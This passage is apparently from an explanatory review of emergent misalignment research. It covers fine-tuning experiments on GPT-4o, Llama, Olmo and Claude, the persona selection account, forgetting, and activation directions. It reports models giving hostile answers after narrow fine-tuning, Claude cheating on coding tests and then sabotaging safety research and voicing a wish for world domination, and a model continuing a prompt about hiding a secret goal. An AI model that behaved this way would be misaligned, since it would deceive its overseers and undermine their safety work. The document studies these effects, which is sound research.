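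Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and with reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat. The table includes one result from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and two from *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of methods in this field. Gupta and colleagues used odd but harmless data, such as statements of unpopular tastes.

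| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion weights | Bad medical advice | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Unpopular aesthetic tastes | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Unusual texts about excrement | 4.5% |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because another language model judges the answers and researchers set up the judging differently. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers in several ways, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. Test sets are often small too, and Betley and colleagues' main set had only eight questions. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful data had an effect that harmless data would not, but GPT-4o's 20% is well above what the harmless datasets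 produced.

### Harmless data with wide effects

In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Bird names contain no information about American history, so the model must have linked them with the period in which people used them. They also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil one from that film.

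Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found similar shifts in political views. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that leaned right in one version and left in another. Each version moved the model's answers in the same direction as its own lean on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

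As well as shifting the model left or right, fine-tuning on either version apparently made extreme answers more likely whichever way the prompt leaned. Graham and colleagues also used prompts that invite extreme left-wing answers and scored the replies for extremity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.11, the left-leaning model 0.37 and the right-leaning model 0.31.

To test how much of the shift the original model could already produce, the researchers put five of the training examples in its prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so any effect has to come from associations the model already has. The answers shifted in the same direction, but much less. These associations could have come from GPT-4.1's post-training, but pretraining text is the more likely source, because people with right-wing views on economics often hold right-wing views on crime and write about both.

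The right-wing version of a dataset about music already contained a character. Its answers came from an invented conservative, working-class American who likes country music, so a model fine-tuned on them had less to infer than the model trained on economics. After fine-tuning on 100 of these answers, the music model gave extreme replies to 51% of open questions about social groups, compared with 28% for the right-leaning economics model and none for the original model.

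### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post published by Anthropic in February, offered an explanation that covers both the hostile answers and the bird names. To predict speeches, novels and forum arguments, a base model has to predict what particular people would write, so it learns to imitate a great many personas. On their account, post-training selects one of these, a helpful character called the Assistant, and refines it. The model remains uncertain about what the Assistant is like, and each training example counts as evidence:

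new share of a character ∝ old share × probability that the character would give this answer

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are rescaled so that they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the Assistant is a careful helper, a 9.9% chance that it is a careless programmer and a 0.1% chance that it is a malicious one. The careful helper gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, and the other two do so 50% of the time. After three flawed answers, the careful helper is almost ruled out, the probability of the careless programmer is 99%, and that of the malicious one is 1%, ten times what it was at the start.

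The control experiment fits this formula. A careful helper also supplies insecure code when the user asks for it, so the answers are no longer evidence for one character over another, and the shares barely change.

But with these numbers, more training would never raise the probability of malice above 1%, because both programmers would be equally likely to write the flaws. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the persona account could have explained a harmless fine-tuned model just as well. One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the data look deliberate. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The commenter answered that lazy programmers do this too, but admitted that the bird names were harder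 to explain away.

Even a slight sign of intent would greatly increase the malicious programmer's share. If he gives such answers 60% of the time instead of 50%, his share reaches 28% after 20 examples and 99% after 50. After 6,000 examples it would be almost 100%, yet GPT-4o still answered normally about four times out of five. The formula can explain the direction of a change, but it predicts the size poorly.

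### Characters in behaviour and in activations

Marks and colleagues collect three kinds of evidence. The first is that assistants sometimes behave like people or fictional characters in ways their developers had no apparent reason to train. For example, assistants write of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

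This is the weakest evidence, because any model trained on human text will tend to write like a human, whether or not it has a persistent character, and a prompt about a secret goal is almost a request for a story.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model responded in German. The training had included no examples of this, so a description of the character was enough to change how the model played it. Anthropic adds in *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the post, that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this, just as asking for insecure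 code had in the earlier control.

Work on activations provides the most direct link to pretraining. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that grew stronger after fine-tuning on harmful data. Strengthening the pattern produced more misaligned answers, and suppressing it produced fewer. This is causal evidence like that from the Othello experiments, but for a much vaguer variable than board positions. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space that separates assistant-like characters from others, and it was already present in the base models.

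Marks and colleagues warn that researchers could find patterns inherited from pretraining easier to recognise than patterns that post-training creates. The known patterns may therefore be a biased sample that overstates how much comes from pretraining.

### What could refute the account

Several results would count against the persona account. Researchers might find that a model represents the Assistant in a way unrelated to the characters in its training text. Fine-tuning might regularly produce combinations of traits that no person or fictional character would have. Or assistants might behave in ways that resemble nobody in the training text.

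When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, but answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model playing its character badly, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. This is plausible for a model with limited skill, but the explanation is hard to refute from behaviour alone if any strange behaviour can count as bad acting.

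An experiment by Marks and colleagues rules out the strictest version of this view, in which post-training changes nothing except the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the model would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so the Assistant was not speaking. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically treated the outcomes of such flips as about equally likely. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence shows whether the Assistant's preferences leaked into the other characters or the network acquired preferences of its own.

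The researchers who propose this account say they are unsure how complete it is. One extreme possibility is that the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters it simulates have goals. At the other extreme, the network has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, and so pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

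Marks and colleagues also don't know whether the account will hold under heavier post-training. Networks have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters to copy. The more computation developers use for this kind of training, the less the result may resemble anyone in the corpus. Post-training grew a lot in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not found the account any less useful by the end of that year, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

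### Forgetting as a simpler explanation

Fine-tuning makes models forget, as the chemistry and music experiments showed, and an assistant can forget its safety training. Even without a change of character, some of its answers might then revert to the range found in ordinary web text, which includes hostile ones.

Gupta and colleagues' results with harmless data are consistent with this, and so is a finding by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. A good chemistry answer doesn't seem to be evidence of a bad character, although someone who favors the persona explanation might reply that a chemist writing on a forum also differs from the polite Assistant.

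Forgetting safety training can't explain all of these effects. A control model trained on much the same insecure code, but with prompts that requested it, should have forgotten about as much safety training, yet it stayed well behaved. Forgetting also doesn't explain why training on old bird names makes a model respond as if it were the nineteenth century, or why two sets of economics answers shift a model in opposite directions. Graham and colleagues' models stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy on school mathematics problems. Forgetting probably accounts for part of the misalignment in many experiments, particularly where the rates are low, but the specific shifts need an explanation based on what the examples imply.

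### An uneven effect

Harmful fine-tuning affects a model's answers unevenly, which suggests that it doesn't simply replace the Assistant with a villain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, average harmlessness scores for different questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. The model's activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning explained 20–50% of this variation. Scores also tended to correlate weakly with those of the base model, at about 0.3.

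Li and colleagues found a simpler predictor. They collected 822 real user prompts and measured how far each one lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the prompt's activations and the average for the training prompts)

The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evil score of the answers averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that scores always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no relationship (−0.07). The −0.73 makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

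The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. This is hard to explain on the persona account, since giving dangerous medical advice reflects just as badly on a person's character when the advice is written as code.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona, but their comparison shows a clear difference in some models and none in others. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models told to act evil. The average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil prompt. However, the −0.08 averages very different results. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation was about the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as with fine-tuning (−0.65), while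 for Google's Gemma 3 the evil prompt gave +0.69.

Their evidence against a single evil persona is stronger. They extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of each fine-tuned version of Olmo 3.1. This is a pattern that researchers can add to make a model's answers worse or remove to make them better. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were unrelated. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

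Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reached a compatible result by measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

Marks and colleagues' account allows for more than one bad character, and for a model to play different ones in different contexts. Bad medical advice might suggest a malicious adviser, for example, while insecure code might suggest a sarcastic programmer. The account is therefore compatible with the uneven results, but it didn't predict them. A question's distance from the training data helps predict whether it will get an evil answer, but doesn't explain why a model trained on faulty code should recommend enslaving humanity instead of just writing faulty answers. Both accounts could be right, with the training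 data determining which character appears and a question's similarity to that data determining how often.

### Narrow data and real training

Nearly all these experiments are artificial in that every training example pushes the model in the same direction. Graham and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' argument that purely narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training, which would mix a few bad examples with a great deal of ordinary text. When Graham and colleagues added generic data to their training sets, the political shift persisted. Anthropic's experience with models cheating on coding tasks is also closer to practice, because developers train models to pass automatic tests and models find ways to cheat on them.

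Small details of a dataset can also mislead researchers about how lasting the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this apparent correction was mostly due to a difference in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour repeatedly.

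### Whether anyone predicted it

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Soligo, Turner and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict it. The idea that language models imitate characters already existed. Marks and colleagues trace it to at least 2022 and don't claim it as their own. Someone who took the idea seriously could have predicted that training on insecure code would bring out a malicious character. The experts' failure to do so gives some support to the complaint that the persona account explains results mainly after the fact.

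Soligo and colleagues looked for a reason in the training process and found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving in general is a more stable and more efficient solution. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they varied how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. None of their runs learned the advice equally well while staying clearly better behaved elsewhere. These results help explain why the behaviour spreads, but not why a general solution was so easy to find. One plausible reason is that the model was pretrained on text full of consistent characters.

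Marks and colleagues made at least one prediction from the persona account before they knew the result. They recommended adding stories about admirable AI systems to the pretraining corpus in a draft they finished before *Alignment Pretraining* appeared. They later cited that paper's experiment as finding that good examples of AI behaviour lead to a better-behaved assistant and bad examples to a worse one. In the base models, the good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. A more demanding test would be to write down which traits a new dataset should and should not change before fine-tuning the model on it.
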